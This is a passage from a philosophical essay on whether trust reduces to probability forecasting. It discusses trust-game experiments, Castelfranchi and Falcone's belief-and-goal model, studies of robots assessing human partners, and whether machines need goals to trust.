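A defender of Gambetta could also reject the claim, which both sides accept, that the word "trust" is useless if it just means a high enough probability that another agent will perform. Neither side considers this reply. Reducing one thing to another doesn't make the word for it useless. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the average energy of its molecules, but people still find the word "temperature" useful. "Trust" could be useful in the same way, so Gambetta may be right about what the word means even if Williamson is right that it adds nothing to an economist's calculation.

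### What people do in a trust game

If trust were only a high enough probability, people should be as willing to take a risk on another person as on a lottery with the same odds and stakes. Economists can test this with money. In 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the experiment now known as the trust game. One player receives some money and can send any of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to give back. The players never meet and play only once, so the stranger has nothing to gain by returning money. A sender who expected strangers to act only in their own interest would keep her money. But in this experiment and many later ones, people sent money and strangers often returned some.

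These results do not refute Gambetta, since the senders may have thought that most strangers were decent. To test his view, an experimenter also needs to know how likely the senders thought a return was, and what chance of winning they would accept in a lottery. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two studies that measured both. Participants could keep $5 or give it to a partner, in which case it became $20. The partner could then return $10 or keep everything. The participants also estimated how likely their partner was to return the money, and gave the lowest chance of winning at which they would risk $5 on a lottery to win $10.

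| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast that the partner would return $10 | 45% | 59% |
| Average odds demanded from the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose forecast met the odds they demanded | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who gave the money | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who returned $10 | 79% | 90% |

Judging by the participants' own figures, only 30% of them should have given their partner the money, but about twice as many did. They had underestimated their partners, 79% of whom returned $10. Giving the money was therefore worth $7.90 on average, compared with $5 for keeping it, but the participants did not know this when they chose.

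Dunning and colleagues considered whether self-interest or kindness could explain the choice. If participants wanted to look good, they should have given less often when the choice was completely private, but they gave just as often. They gave less often when the choice was hypothetical, even though they could then have looked good without giving up any money. They also didn't seem to be giving for their partner's benefit. In one experiment, participants were no keener to bet on a lottery that would pay a second person the same prize if they won than on one that paid only themselves.

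Dunning and colleagues think that people give the money because they feel they ought to. Keeping it would suggest that the partner is dishonest, which would insult a stranger who has done nothing wrong. In one study, they removed the insult by having the partner flip a coin to decide whether to return the money. The share of participants who gave it fell from 67% to 44%, although the coin made it slightly more likely that they would get something back. Participants also rated keeping the money as less rude when the partner had to flip a coin.

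Williamson suggested that one possible reason the girl accepted the young man's company was that she couldn't think of a polite refusal on the spot. He used this to argue that the word "trust" explained nothing about her choice. Dunning and colleagues found the same reluctance to give offence, but they treat it as a large part of what trust is in such games.

People's feelings about the choice fit this explanation. Participants rated how tense, anxious or guilty they would feel about giving the money and about keeping it. The difference between these ratings explained 13% of the variation in what they chose, compared with 9% for their forecasts and 0.3% for their tolerance of risk. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and forecasts did matter, since people gave more often when they expected their partner to repay them, and raising their expectations made them give more. But 41% of those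 who gave the money said they did not want to or had mixed feelings about it, while only 18% said they should not or had mixed feelings about whether they should.

People also seem to distinguish the trust game from a gamble when the payoffs are identical. Dunning and colleagues had 121 students in one study and 97 in another play two games with the same payoffs. Each student could take a safe $5 or risk it for $10, which they would receive only if their partner cooperated. In the trust game, the student moved first and the partner responded, while in the other game, which resembled a prisoner's dilemma, both moved at once. In the trust game, 63% of students in the first study and 56% in the second took the risk, compared with 31% and 36% in the other game. Students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, but this explained only part of the gap. When the experimenters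 told them afterwards that the games were largely equivalent, many looked puzzled and checked their questionnaires again.

In 2004, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser had found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared the lowest odds people would accept when another person decided the outcome with the lowest they would accept when chance did. People demanded better odds from a person, apparently because losing money through someone's choice feels worse than losing it through bad luck. Researchers call this betrayal aversion.

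The findings of Dunning and colleagues are hard to reconcile with betrayal aversion as a general explanation of why people do or don't trust. If the people who wanted 62% odds from a lottery were averse to betrayal, they should have wanted higher odds from a partner, but most gave the money when the average forecast was 45%. Participants did expect to feel betrayed if their partner kept everything, but how betrayed they expected to feel did not correlate with what they chose.

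Both results may be right, because the experimenters asked for different things. Someone who states the lowest odds she would accept hasn't refused anybody, but someone who has to say yes or no to a particular partner can only keep her money by treating that partner as a likely cheat. A person could dislike being betrayed more than being unlucky, and also dislike insulting a stranger. The first feeling would raise the odds she demands, and the second would make her give the money anyway. In either case, she treats a person's choice differently from a lottery with the same odds, which the purchasing program does not do.

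### Betrayal as one more cost

Gambetta never claimed that people care only about money, so a defender of his view can accept all of these results by adding feelings to the calculation. If betrayal hurts, that hurt is a further loss, and it should raise the probability that a trustor demands. Suppose a human buyer loses 10 on a late order, and being betrayed by the supplier would hurt her as much as losing another 6. She should order only if the probability that the supplier will cooperate is above 16/20, or 80%, whereas 71% would be enough if the loss involved no betrayal. Her behaviour would show betrayal aversion, but she would still be comparing a probability with a threshold.

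Marsh takes this approach in a note about a tired wife who wonders whether to ask her husband to cook dinner. A refusal would hurt because they are close, and Marsh says a programmer can easily simulate the hurt by setting a large penalty for being let down by someone close.

The felt obligation to trust can go into the calculation in the same way. A participant who demands a 62% chance of $10 before she will risk $5 values a certain $5 at 62% of what $10 is worth to her. If she thinks there is a 45% chance that her partner will return $10, giving the money is worth only 45% of what $10 is worth to her. She will still give it if the discomfort of refusing outweighs the difference, which is 17% of the value of $10. In the second study, the gap between the average figures was 16 points, so a feeling of about the same size would be enough. These are group averages, but they show that the feeling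 would not have to be very strong when only $5 is at stake.

This reply can explain anything, because a theorist can invent a cost to fit whatever someone chooses. To avoid this, the defender needs a measure of the cost that doesn't depend on the choice. Dunning and colleagues have one for the discomfort of refusing to trust, since participants rated that discomfort themselves and their ratings predicted what they did. Their ratings of the pain of betrayal did not predict what they did. So these experiments support adding a cost for refusing to trust, but not one for being betrayed.

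Dunning and colleagues would probably resist counting even the first of these drawbacks. They think the tension and guilt are signs of a social norm, and that this norm makes people give the money. On their account, people are choosing between two ways of treating someone and think less about what will happen afterwards. But they allow that people may get some value from the act itself, such as avoiding the guilt of not trusting, and a defender of Gambetta can include that value in the calculation.

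Even if the sums work out, defending Gambetta's definition by counting betrayal as a loss has a problem. Suppose that Martin becomes less dependable, and both Ruth and Daniel now put the chance that he will come to a meeting at 75%. Each of them gains 4 by counting on him if he comes and loses 10 if he doesn't. Daniel would also feel betrayed, which adds 6 to his loss, while Ruth would feel no more betrayed than she would by a late bus. Counting on Martin is therefore worthwhile for Ruth if the chance is above 71%, and for Daniel if it is above 80%, so Gambetta's definition implies that Ruth trusts Martin and Daniel doesn't. But Daniel's feeling of betrayal was what suggested that he was the one who trusted Martin, and counting it as a loss makes him the less trusting of the two.

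The defender might accept this and say that Daniel has simply become more careful about Martin, as people do when a friend lets them down too often. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Martin's absence would be a betrayal for Daniel and only a nuisance for Ruth. The number 6 represents how much worse the absence would be for Daniel, but not what in his attitude to Martin makes it worse.

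The experiments cannot settle this, because they measure whether people hand over money, and people can do that without trusting anyone. A participant who expects her partner to keep everything but gives him the $5 to avoid being rude has relied on him in some sense, but many people would say she was only being polite. Dunning and colleagues conclude that the parts of trust can occur separately in these games, since people think cynically about strangers but act as if they trusted them. The results therefore count against the idea that a forecast of repayment, together with a general attitude to risk, determines who will act trustingly, but they are weaker evidence about the attitude of trust itself. They also come from games between strangers with small sums, and "It's only $5" was the most common reason participants gave for handing over the money.

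A programmer could make the purchasing program imitate either result. She could add a penalty of 6 for supplier failures but not for wet days, and the program's threshold would then be 80% for a supplier and 71% for the weather. Or she could add a penalty for turning a supplier down, and the program would place orders despite unfavourable forecasts. Either way, it would still calculate its estimate of 0.75 for the supplier from eight successes and two failures, just as it would for rain.

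## What does judging the other agent add to a probability?

The purchasing program had only a record of its supplier's successes and failures, but Castelfranchi and Falcone think that trust in another agent is a set of beliefs about what that agent can do, what it intends to do and why the trustor needs it. The trustor still arrives at a probability, but derives it from these beliefs.

### What the robot would have to believe

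Their list has seven main beliefs. The table applies them to the harvesting robot and its haulier.

| Belief | What the robot believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | The haulier is able to bring a cover that will keep the grain dry |
| Disposition | He will actually bring it |
| Dependence | The robot needs him, or at least does better with him than without him |
| Fulfilment | The grain will stay dry, thanks to him |
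| Willingness | He has decided to come and intends to do so |
| Persistence | He won't change his mind, for instance if someone offers him a better-paid job |
| Self-confidence | He knows that he can do it |

The core beliefs on the list are about competence and disposition, and a trustor can hold them about a trustee that has no mind. If the farm had a motorised cover, the robot could believe that the cover was big enough and would unroll on time. But a haulier will come only if he intends to, so a person's disposition consists of willingness and persistence. To believe that he is willing and persistent, the robot needs what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including ones that differ from its own. The self-confidence belief is more complex, since it is about what the haulier believes about himself.

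Not everything on the list seems necessary for trust. Some people constantly doubt themselves but never let anyone down, and their friends trust them anyway. The dependence belief may not be necessary either if trust can exist without reliance, as with the woman who trusts her neighbour with her keys but never needs to hand them over. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the narrower case of someone who is about to delegate a task.

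They call trust in the haulier's own abilities and motives internal trust, and trust in the circumstances, such as the state of the road, external trust. Someone can trust a friend completely and still think the friend is attempting the impossible, or think a job is easy and still doubt the person doing it. Each kind of trust can also make up for a lack of the other. For example, the robot can manage with a less dependable haulier if the road is good and the weather is settled.

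### Two ways to get 36%

Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the credibility of several beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

willingness = intention × persistence

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Opportunity covers the external conditions, and the other factors concern the haulier. If the robot puts all four basic factors at 0.9, its degree of trust is only 0.66. Each factor would have to be about 0.97 for the degree of trust to reach the 90% that the robot originally took from past deliveries.

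Suppose one factor falls to 0.5. In the first case below, the road to the farm often floods. In the second, the road is fine but the haulier hasn't made up his mind.

| | Road often floods | Haulier is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ability | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Intention | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Degree of trust | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| If the farm makes the road safe (opportunity 1) | 0.73 | 0.41 |
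| If the haulier firmly decides to come (intention 1) | 0.41 | 0.73 |

A robot that had only the 36% figure could not tell which remedy to try. Finding another haulier would not help in the first case, because he would have to use the same road. In the second case, switching to a haulier whose intention the robot put at 0.9 would raise the probability to 66%. The robot could also try to change the original haulier's mind by offering him more money or explaining what the rain would do to the wheat.

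Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people may decide differently in the two cases even though the overall risk is the same. Someone might take a chance on the road but refuse to depend on a man who hasn't decided. Gambetta's definition doesn't distinguish between the cases, since the probability of cooperation is 36% in both.

Mr Brown, the anxious father who asked about the young man's character rather than for a number, needs the same kind of information. He could talk to the young man to try to change his intention, or use a chaperone to remove the opportunity. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that an economist can include promises, friendship and rules by treating them as rewards or penalties. But they think this leaves out that learning about a rule can give someone a new goal. It also leaves out ability, because training can make a person more likely to succeed without making success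 more rewarding.

### When the factors are not independent

Multiplying the factors gives the right probability only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone say they assume. Suppose the road floods on half of all afternoons, and the haulier listens to the traffic news, decides to come whenever the road is open and stays at home otherwise. Opportunity and intention are then both 0.5. With ability and persistence each at 0.9, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.20. The real chance is about 0.41, because the days when he doesn't intend to come are the same days when the road is flooded.

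The robot could avoid this mistake by using the probability that the haulier intends to come *if the road is open*. That probability is 1, which makes the product correct. But it describes his intention only on days when the road is open, so it no longer clearly separates trust in him from trust in the circumstances.

Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves describe such influences. They write that someone who trusts another's abilities also trusts him to create opportunities and deal with problems. For example, a resourceful haulier who hears that the road may flood will set out at noon. Self-confidence probably affects intention too, since people seldom intend to do what they think they can't.

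The robot can also change the factors by acting on its estimate. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* points out that a machine's decisions about whom to trust with a task, and how it communicates them, can affect how people work with it. If the robot phones the haulier every ten minutes because it doubts that he intends to come, he may become less willing to. So the product is at best a rough guide, but the robot still has good reason to keep the factors separate.

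### Is an evaluation just a more detailed forecast?

The two 36% cases show that the trustor needs to know more than a single probability, but the extra information might just be more forecasting. A statistician could build a causal model of the haulier, with separate variables for the road, his lorry, his intention and his persistence. The model would give 36% in both cases and also show which remedy worked. The statistician could do this without any special attitude towards the haulier, as the mechanic did with the car's brakes.

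The fact that the haulier has a mind does little to distinguish trust from forecasting, because the statistician can estimate his intention from what he says and does and add it to the model as another variable. A chess player who works out what her opponent is planning has a theory of his mind, but she uses it to beat him. So even if trusting a person requires a theory of mind, having one is not enough.

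A better reply draws on Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of competence, in which believing that the haulier is competent means believing that he is useful for something the robot wants. This is an evaluation of him as good or bad for a goal, whereas a causal model covers only what he is likely to do. Similarly, Paglieri and Castelfranchi argue in *Trust in Relevance* that information gets its value only from goals. In their example, someone asks a friend for a dinner recipe and hears that the weather in Bali is perfect for the beach. The answer may be true and complete, but it is useless to her.

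Suppose a grain dealer will make money if the robot's wheat spoils, and he has the same causal model of the haulier as the robot, with the same numbers. The haulier's punctuality is good for the robot and bad for the dealer, and a student writing a thesis on rural transport may have no reason to call it either. Their forecasts are identical but their evaluations differ, so an evaluation cannot be just a forecast, however detailed.

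This answers the objection as stated but does little to advance the theory. The robot and the dealer differ only in what they want. Someone with a causal model and a goal can work out who is good for that goal without any further attitude. The evaluation would then be a detailed forecast combined with a goal, and Ruth already had a goal when she relied on Martin for the figures. She could also have believed that he was able, willing and unlikely to change his mind, and still have thought of him much as she thought of her bus.

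Evaluation may also be too easy to achieve. Paglieri and Castelfranchi accept that a system can evaluate information implicitly, if it is designed to prioritise what is relevant to its goals. The purchasing program uses delivery records and ignores the colour of the supplier's vans, so if it has goals, it may already be evaluating in this sense.

The formula also leaves out *why* the haulier is willing. If the farm manager is blackmailing him, he may intend to come more firmly than a haulier who has given his word, and the formula would assign him a higher degree of trust. Yet blackmail was one of Baier's examples of reliance without trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a trustor's picture of the other may include his goodwill, morality and shared values, but in the formula these matter only if they make him more likely to succeed.

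### Trust based on experience alone

Castelfranchi and Falcone concede in a footnote that rational trust can come from simple learning, where the trustor predicts a result from repeated experience without understanding the process behind it. A customer who has used the same garage for twenty years may trust it without ever wondering why its repairs last. But the purchasing program's estimate is based on the same kind of experience.

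They could say that the footnote is only about where beliefs come from. The customer still believes that the mechanic is competent and willing, but her only reason is experience. But a record of results does not show which belief it supports. If the haulier came on nine days out of ten, he may have been willing every day and able to come on 90% of them, or able every day and willing on 90%. To tell these apart, the robot would need other evidence, such as what he said on the day he didn't come.

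If experience without such evidence is enough for trust, then trust does not require separate beliefs about ability and willingness. These beliefs would still help explain why someone trusts and help decide what to do when trust is low, but that is a weaker claim than saying that trust consists of them. The purchasing program has a better case for counting as a trustor under this weaker claim than under the rest of the theory.

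### Robots that assess their human partners

Most research on trust between people and robots asks whether people trust the robot. A few groups have built robots that estimate how far to rely on a person. In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues gave the humanoid robot Pepper a simple theory of mind and tested it with a game psychologists had used with 90 children aged three to five. An informant puts a sticker in one of two places and tells the robot where to look. "Helpers" always give the right place and "trickers" always give the wrong one.

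The robot first plays six rounds with each informant and follows all the advice. It then builds a Bayesian network for that informant, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The network links what the informant believes, what he says, what the robot believes and what it does. Vinanzi and colleagues made two versions of the robot. After bad advice, the "mature" version records that the tricker knew where the sticker was and pointed to the other place, while the "immature" version records that he believed what he said.

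In the next round, the mature robot gave a 65% probability to the place the helper suggested but only 35% to the place the tricker suggested, so with the tricker it looked in the other place. The immature robot gave 65% to both suggestions, and the tricker fooled it. Among the children, too, only the five-year-olds could tell helpers from trickers. The researchers decided in advance which robot would be mature, so the experiment shows that their model can reproduce both kinds of behaviour, but not that a robot can learn to recognise deception without having its maturity set for it.

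The tricker is also a problem for the list of beliefs. Once the mature robot knows what he is like, his advice is as useful as the helper's, because the robot only has to do the opposite. He can point to the wrong place, he intends to, he never changes his mind, and the robot finds the sticker thanks to him. According to the list, the robot could trust him to lie. But Vinanzi and colleagues count this as distrust, and most people would agree, presumably because he is trying to make the robot fail. The list seems to lack a belief about whether the other person is on the trustor's side.

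When the robot meets a stranger, it builds a network from its memories of other people, giving extra weight to surprising events, such as a trick by someone who had always been helpful. In simulations, robots that had mostly met trickers tended to distrust the next person they met. This may be a sensible way to forecast a stranger's behaviour, but it is hardly a judgement of the stranger, since the robot has no information about that person.

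A later robot separates ability from willingness even less. Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021), in *The collaborative mind*, simulated a robot that helps people put four coloured blocks in a line according to a rule. If the robot trusts its partner, it predicts which blocks he wants next and hands them to him. If it doesn't trust him and he has already broken the rule, it corrects the line and finishes it. The robot trusts anyone with at least as many successes as failures in its memory, and begins with four imaginary successes.

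Adding trust raised the share of correct lines by an average of 0.33 across seven simulated partners. With a partner who always failed, the share rose from 0 to 0.97. With a partner who succeeded 50 times and then failed 50 times, it stayed at 0.5 because the robot's memory still held more successes (54) than failures (50) at the end. When the failures came first, the share rose to 0.97.

These gains came from distrust, since the robot improved the result only when it stopped relying on its partner. A robot that never trusted anyone would probably have done at least as well by this measure, which includes no penalty for supervision. Vinanzi and colleagues also treated deliberate and accidental mistakes alike, so their robot would rate a clumsy partner the same as a saboteur, even though only the saboteur needs watching and the clumsy partner needs help.

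Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to keep the two apart. They call a machine's assessment of someone's trustworthiness "artificial trust", and *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) acknowledges that it differs from human trust. The researchers wanted to know what a machine could observe to judge a person's ability, benevolence and integrity. In their experiment, 54 people spent ten minutes fetching products in a virtual supermarket for two artificial agents. The agents followed a script and did not assess anyone. The researchers used speed as a sign of ability, favouring one agent as a sign of benevolence, and lying or giving up as signs of low integrity.

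Participants' ratings of their own trustworthiness correlated at 0.5 with the share of one agent's requests they fulfilled. But hardly anyone lied or gave up, so the experiment provided little evidence about integrity. Many participants said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, and about half said they had chosen easy ones. Centeio Jorge and colleagues concluded that what people did depended mainly on their strategy and on the benefits and drawbacks of each task.

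They also admit that giving up can indicate a lack of ability, although they counted it as a lack of integrity because they thought everyone could do the task. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes a similar problem in a game where people could collect points for themselves or for the team. Someone who collects many points for himself may be selfish, or may just be good at collecting points.

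In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (2025), Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues built an agent for a simulated rescue mission, based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's model. The agent stores separate scores for a person's competence and willingness at each task, which start at 0 and change with what the person does. If someone lies about where a critically injured victim is, both scores fall by 0.4. A lie is clearly a reason to lower the willingness score, but less clearly a reason to lower the competence score, because a person has to know where the victim is in order to lie about it.

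The agent adds its scores for competence and willingness instead of multiplying them, so one can compensate for the other. A very capable but reluctant rescuer, with scores of 0.8 and −0.4, gets the same total as someone with 0.2 for each. The agent relies on a person only if the total is high enough and it has seen enough consistent behaviour. In a study with 120 people, participants trusted the agent more and were more satisfied when it explained its assessment of them, but showing the assessment as a graphic had neither effect. The study compared ways of communicating the agent's trust, so it did not establish whether the agent had judged people correctly.

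In her doctoral thesis, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Centeio Jorge describes willingness as weighing rewards against effort and time, and says it is hard for both people and machines to infer. She suggests that machines could ask. If the robot asks the haulier whether he is coming, it may learn more about his intention from his answer than from a list of past deliveries, but it then has to decide whether to believe him. It could check how often he has kept his word and treat his answer as one more piece of data, as Ruth might, whereas Daniel asked Martin the same question and took his word for it.

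## Must a machine have goals of its own before it can trust?

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe their model of trust as both "belief-based" and "goal-based" in *Trust Theory* (2010). Under this model, the harvesting robot's beliefs about the haulier count as trust only if the robot has a goal that his delivery serves, because without goals it couldn't care whether he came.

Andrew Jones, a computer scientist at King's College London, thinks beliefs are enough for trust. In *On the concept of trust*, Jones (2002) identifies two beliefs as the core that the many definitions of trust share. The "rule-belief" is that some rule or regularity applies to the other agent, and the "conformity-belief" is that the agent will follow it. In a later set of slides, *Trust revisited*, he adds that trust doesn't require an intended goal. If he is right, a machine could trust people without wanting anything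 from them.

### Trust as belief in a rule

Jones starts from situations in which people would ordinarily say that one agent trusts another. The slides contain four.

| Situation | Rule-belief | Conformity-belief |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Martin usually comes when there is a meeting | He will go on doing so |
| Obligation | A borrower is obliged to repay a debt | He will repay it |
| Role | A doctor has to meet certain standards | This doctor will meet them |
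| Informing | By convention, a certain statement signals that something is so | It is so |

The 2002 paper has a fifth situation, about intentions and interests, which the slides leave out.

Jones writes these beliefs in logical notation, where B<sub>x</sub> means "x believes that", O means "it is obligatory that", and E<sub>y</sub>Z means "y brings it about that Z". In the obligation case, the rule-belief is B<sub>x</sub>OE<sub>y</sub>Z, so x believes that y is obliged to do Z. The conformity-belief is B<sub>x</sub>(OE<sub>y</sub>Z → E<sub>y</sub>Z), so x believes that if y is obliged to do Z, y will do it. An agent that combines these beliefs will conclude that y will do Z, and neither formula contains a term for what x wants.

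Someone can hold one of the two beliefs without the other. A lender may be sure that a borrower owes her money but suspect that he will never pay. In the regularity case, x has no belief about what y ought to do, so if Martin stays in bed, x sees an exception to a pattern rather than a breach of duty. Kant's neighbours believed that he kept regular hours and would continue to, so on Jones's account they trusted him, though Baier denied that they did.

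Jones compares the rule in the informing case to saying that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes. If the meat is still raw, something has gone wrong, but nobody has necessarily done anything wrong, so the rule is neither a regularity nor a duty.

Suppose a university runs a program that forecasts whether borrowers will repay their loans. The program stores the terms of each loan, so it represents what each borrower owes and when. It lends no money and loses nothing if a borrower defaults. If its stored data and outputs count as beliefs, then on Jones's account it trusts a borrower whenever it forecasts that he will pay what he owes. The weather program still wouldn't trust anything, but only because the weather isn't an agent, not because the program lacks goals.

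Jones's account does exclude some forecasters, because it requires a rule-belief, which is a belief *that* there is a pattern. A program might learn to lower its forecasts for a borrower every December without representing any rule about him. Its calculations would follow the pattern, but it would have no belief that the pattern exists. The purchasing program, which only counts a supplier's successes and failures, may also lack a rule-belief.

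### Trusting someone without wanting anything

Jones's best evidence is the case of informing. In his example, someone says that Norwegians eat rotten fish, and the listener believes it. She may have no plans involving fish or Norway, yet it is natural to say that she trusted the speaker's word. Castelfranchi and Falcone could reply that she wants her beliefs to be true. But people want that of all their beliefs, including those formed by looking out of the window, so this desire can't be what makes her belief a case of trust.

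People can also trust someone to do what they would rather he didn't. A guilty defendant may trust the judge to be honest while wishing she took bribes.

The regularity case is harder to defend. Suppose a shopkeeper has noticed that the same burglar breaks in whenever her alarm is out of order, and she is sure he will do it again. She has both of the beliefs in Jones's account, but no one would say, except as a joke, that she trusts the burglar to rob her.

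Jones has a way to exclude this case, although he doesn't commit himself to it. Some people hold that trust always involves risk, so the trustor must have an interest in the other agent's compliance. Jones would represent this with a further operator, I<sub>x</sub>A, meaning that x deems A to be in x's interests. The shopkeeper doesn't deem the burglary to be in her interests, so she doesn't trust the burglar. The loan program doesn't deem repayment to be in its interests either, so a forecaster without interests doesn't trust under this condition. The condition also implies that the guilty defendant doesn't trust the judge, which seems wrong, but perhaps he only *believes* that she is honest.

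Once Jones adds interests, he and Castelfranchi are much closer than they appear. Jones rejects the idea that the trustor must have an intention. He distinguishes wants, which concern what an agent deems good for it, from intentions, which are directives it adopts to guide its own actions. A patient under anaesthetic wants her operation to succeed but is taking no action for an intention to guide. Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022) makes a similar distinction. He thinks an agent can have goals it cannot pursue, such as having a sunny day, and that an intention is a goal it has chosen and is ready to act on. So he can agree with Jones that a trustor needn't intend anything and still insist that it must have a goal.

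### Set points, plans, rewards and instructions

Castelfranchi distinguishes an agent's goals from the functions its behaviour serves. A goal is a state that the agent represents and that regulates what it does. The agent compares this representation with the world and, if they don't match, looks for an action that will make them match. A function is an effect that helps explain why a feature or behaviour exists, whether or not the agent represents it. The function of a moth's colouring is to hide it from birds, but the moth isn't trying to hide. Tools have functions too, since people make them for a purpose.

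A thermostat is a borderline case. Its owner sets it to 20 degrees, and it turns on the heating whenever the room is colder. It makes the comparison that Castelfranchi describes, and he uses the engineer's term "set-points" for what goals do. But its only response to a cold room is to signal the boiler, and it still does this when the boiler is broken. Even if it has a goal, it can't trust the boiler, because it doesn't forecast what the boiler will do. The weather program makes forecasts but has no goal for them to matter to.

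The harvesting robot has both. If the haulier cancels, it can phone someone else or take the wheat to a neighbour's barn, and it stops once the grain is safe. A single representation of dry grain in the store explains all these actions. The robot could also meet most of Castelfranchi's conditions for an intention. It must not regard the goal as impossible or already achieved, must have chosen it over competing goals, and must reserve time and other resources for pursuing it. The haulier's delivery can be a step in such a plan, so the robot has something to depend on him for.

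A reward signal, by contrast, is a number that a learning system receives during training, after it has acted. The training procedure adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Suppose engineers train a second robot by rewarding it whenever the grain is dry in the evening, and after thousands of simulated harvests it phones the haulier whenever it sees clouds. It may have learned to represent dry grain and work out how to get it, or it may only have learned to phone when it sees clouds. In the second case, getting dry grain is the function of the phone call, because it explains why the robot makes the call, but it isn't the robot's goal.

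The farmer could find out by building a roof over the wheat. If the robot has the goal of keeping the grain dry and knows what roofs do, it should stop phoning. If it has only a habit, it will phone as before.

Castelfranchi finds the same difference in people. Someone who acts fairly avoids guilt, and this relief may reinforce the behaviour, but her aim is usually to be fair, not to avoid guilt. So an agent's goal may differ from what reinforces its action. By the same reasoning, a system trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal.

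The anticipatory classifier, which learns by checking its own predictions, is an intermediate case. It represents the results it predicts, which Castelfranchi calls "proto-goals", but it responds to the situation rather than working out how to bring about a result. Human habits work the same way, though people can switch between habit and deliberate action. A driver normally stops at a red light without thinking, but she has to decide what to do if an ambulance is behind her with its siren on.

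The last candidate is an instruction. A user might type "keep the wheat dry" into an agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can be given access to email and other tools. This goal comes from outside the agent, but Castelfranchi wouldn't disqualify it for that reason. He thinks people adopt goals from norms and other people's orders, and can form intentions out of duty without wanting to do what duty requires.

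However, an instruction in the agent's input becomes the agent's goal only if it guides what the agent does. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He has the information in a sense, but he can't use it to decide what to do. The agent has as good a claim to a goal as the robot if it hires a haulier, checks that he is coming and finds another when he cancels, but not if it writes an excellent plan for keeping wheat dry and then does nothing.

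### When is it right to say that a machine wants something?

Castelfranchi holds that whether a machine has a goal depends on what is inside it. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both gave more weight to how useful it is for people to describe the machine as having one.

McCarthy (1976), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it is *legitimate* to say that a machine believes or wants something if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand how the machine works, predict its behaviour or repair it. He was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs, which is easy to justify but adds little because we already know how a thermostat works. Such descriptions are more useful for machines whose structure we hardly understand. He also refused to argue with people who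 said that a machine must do some further thing before it could have any mental qualities, preferring to ascribe these qualities one at a time.

Dennett's main example is a computer that plays chess. An opponent could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from its program, which he calls the design stance. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in these ways. The opponent can predict better by asking which move would be most rational, given what the computer knows and that it is trying to win. Dennett calls this the Intentional stance, and he calls anything whose behaviour we can predict this way an Intentional system.

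Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer works for predicting its moves. He doesn't claim that the computer really has them, and he thinks doubt about whether it does is misplaced. We could call them "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. Someone who applied this to the robot would say that it wants dry grain if assuming so is the best way to predict what it will do, and that there is no further question to settle.

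Dennett accepts that whether a machine has goals or trusts anyone can depend on who is asking, since he says a thing is an Intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for explaining and predicting it. The purchasing program's author can calculate its next order from a formula, so she doesn't need the Intentional stance. A supplier who sees only the orders may find it helpful to assume that the program wants punctual deliveries and has lost confidence in him. It would be strange if the program trusted the supplier from his point of view but not from its author's. McCarthy avoids this problem because, on his account, a description can be legitimate even for someone who doesn't need it.

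A more serious disagreement is about whether a useful description can be false. Dennett imagines explorers on a distant planet who find creatures shaped by natural selection. The explorers work out what the creatures need to survive and reproduce, ascribe the corresponding desires, and predict their behaviour successfully. Castelfranchi would object that the explorers may have mistaken functions for goals. He says psychologists often make this mistake with people, when they see behaviour that serves a purpose and infer that the person had that purpose in mind. The same inference fails for the robot that phones at the sight of clouds, because "it wants dry grain" predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly only until the farmer builds the roof.

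Dennett could answer that the roof makes the prediction fail, and that the explorers or the farmer should then adopt a better one. This is a good answer if they can test the system in enough different circumstances. So he and Castelfranchi would usually agree about machines that people have tested thoroughly, and disagree about those that people have only watched doing their normal work.

McCarthy's test of legitimacy is more demanding than he seems to have thought. If someone says that a farmer wants dry grain, we learn that she will work to keep it dry and will mind if it gets wet, but if they say it of the robot, we learn only that it will work to keep the grain dry. McCarthy could ascribe that quality and leave minding aside, as he did with love and hate, which he thought intelligent behaviour didn't require. But Castelfranchi and Falcone said that an agent without goals can't trust *because*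 it can't care. If a machine can have a goal without minding whether it achieves it, having a goal may not be enough for it to trust.

### What a machine could lose

This objection is often put in terms of vulnerability. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, argues that a trustor must take the other's action as a means to one of her own ends, and that trusting puts her at risk. He thinks the more basic risk is a lack of knowledge, since a pedestrian who was certain that a cyclist would stop wouldn't think she was in danger. A forecasting program lacks this knowledge too, because its forecast about the cyclist may be wrong, but unlike the pedestrian, it is in no danger of being hit.

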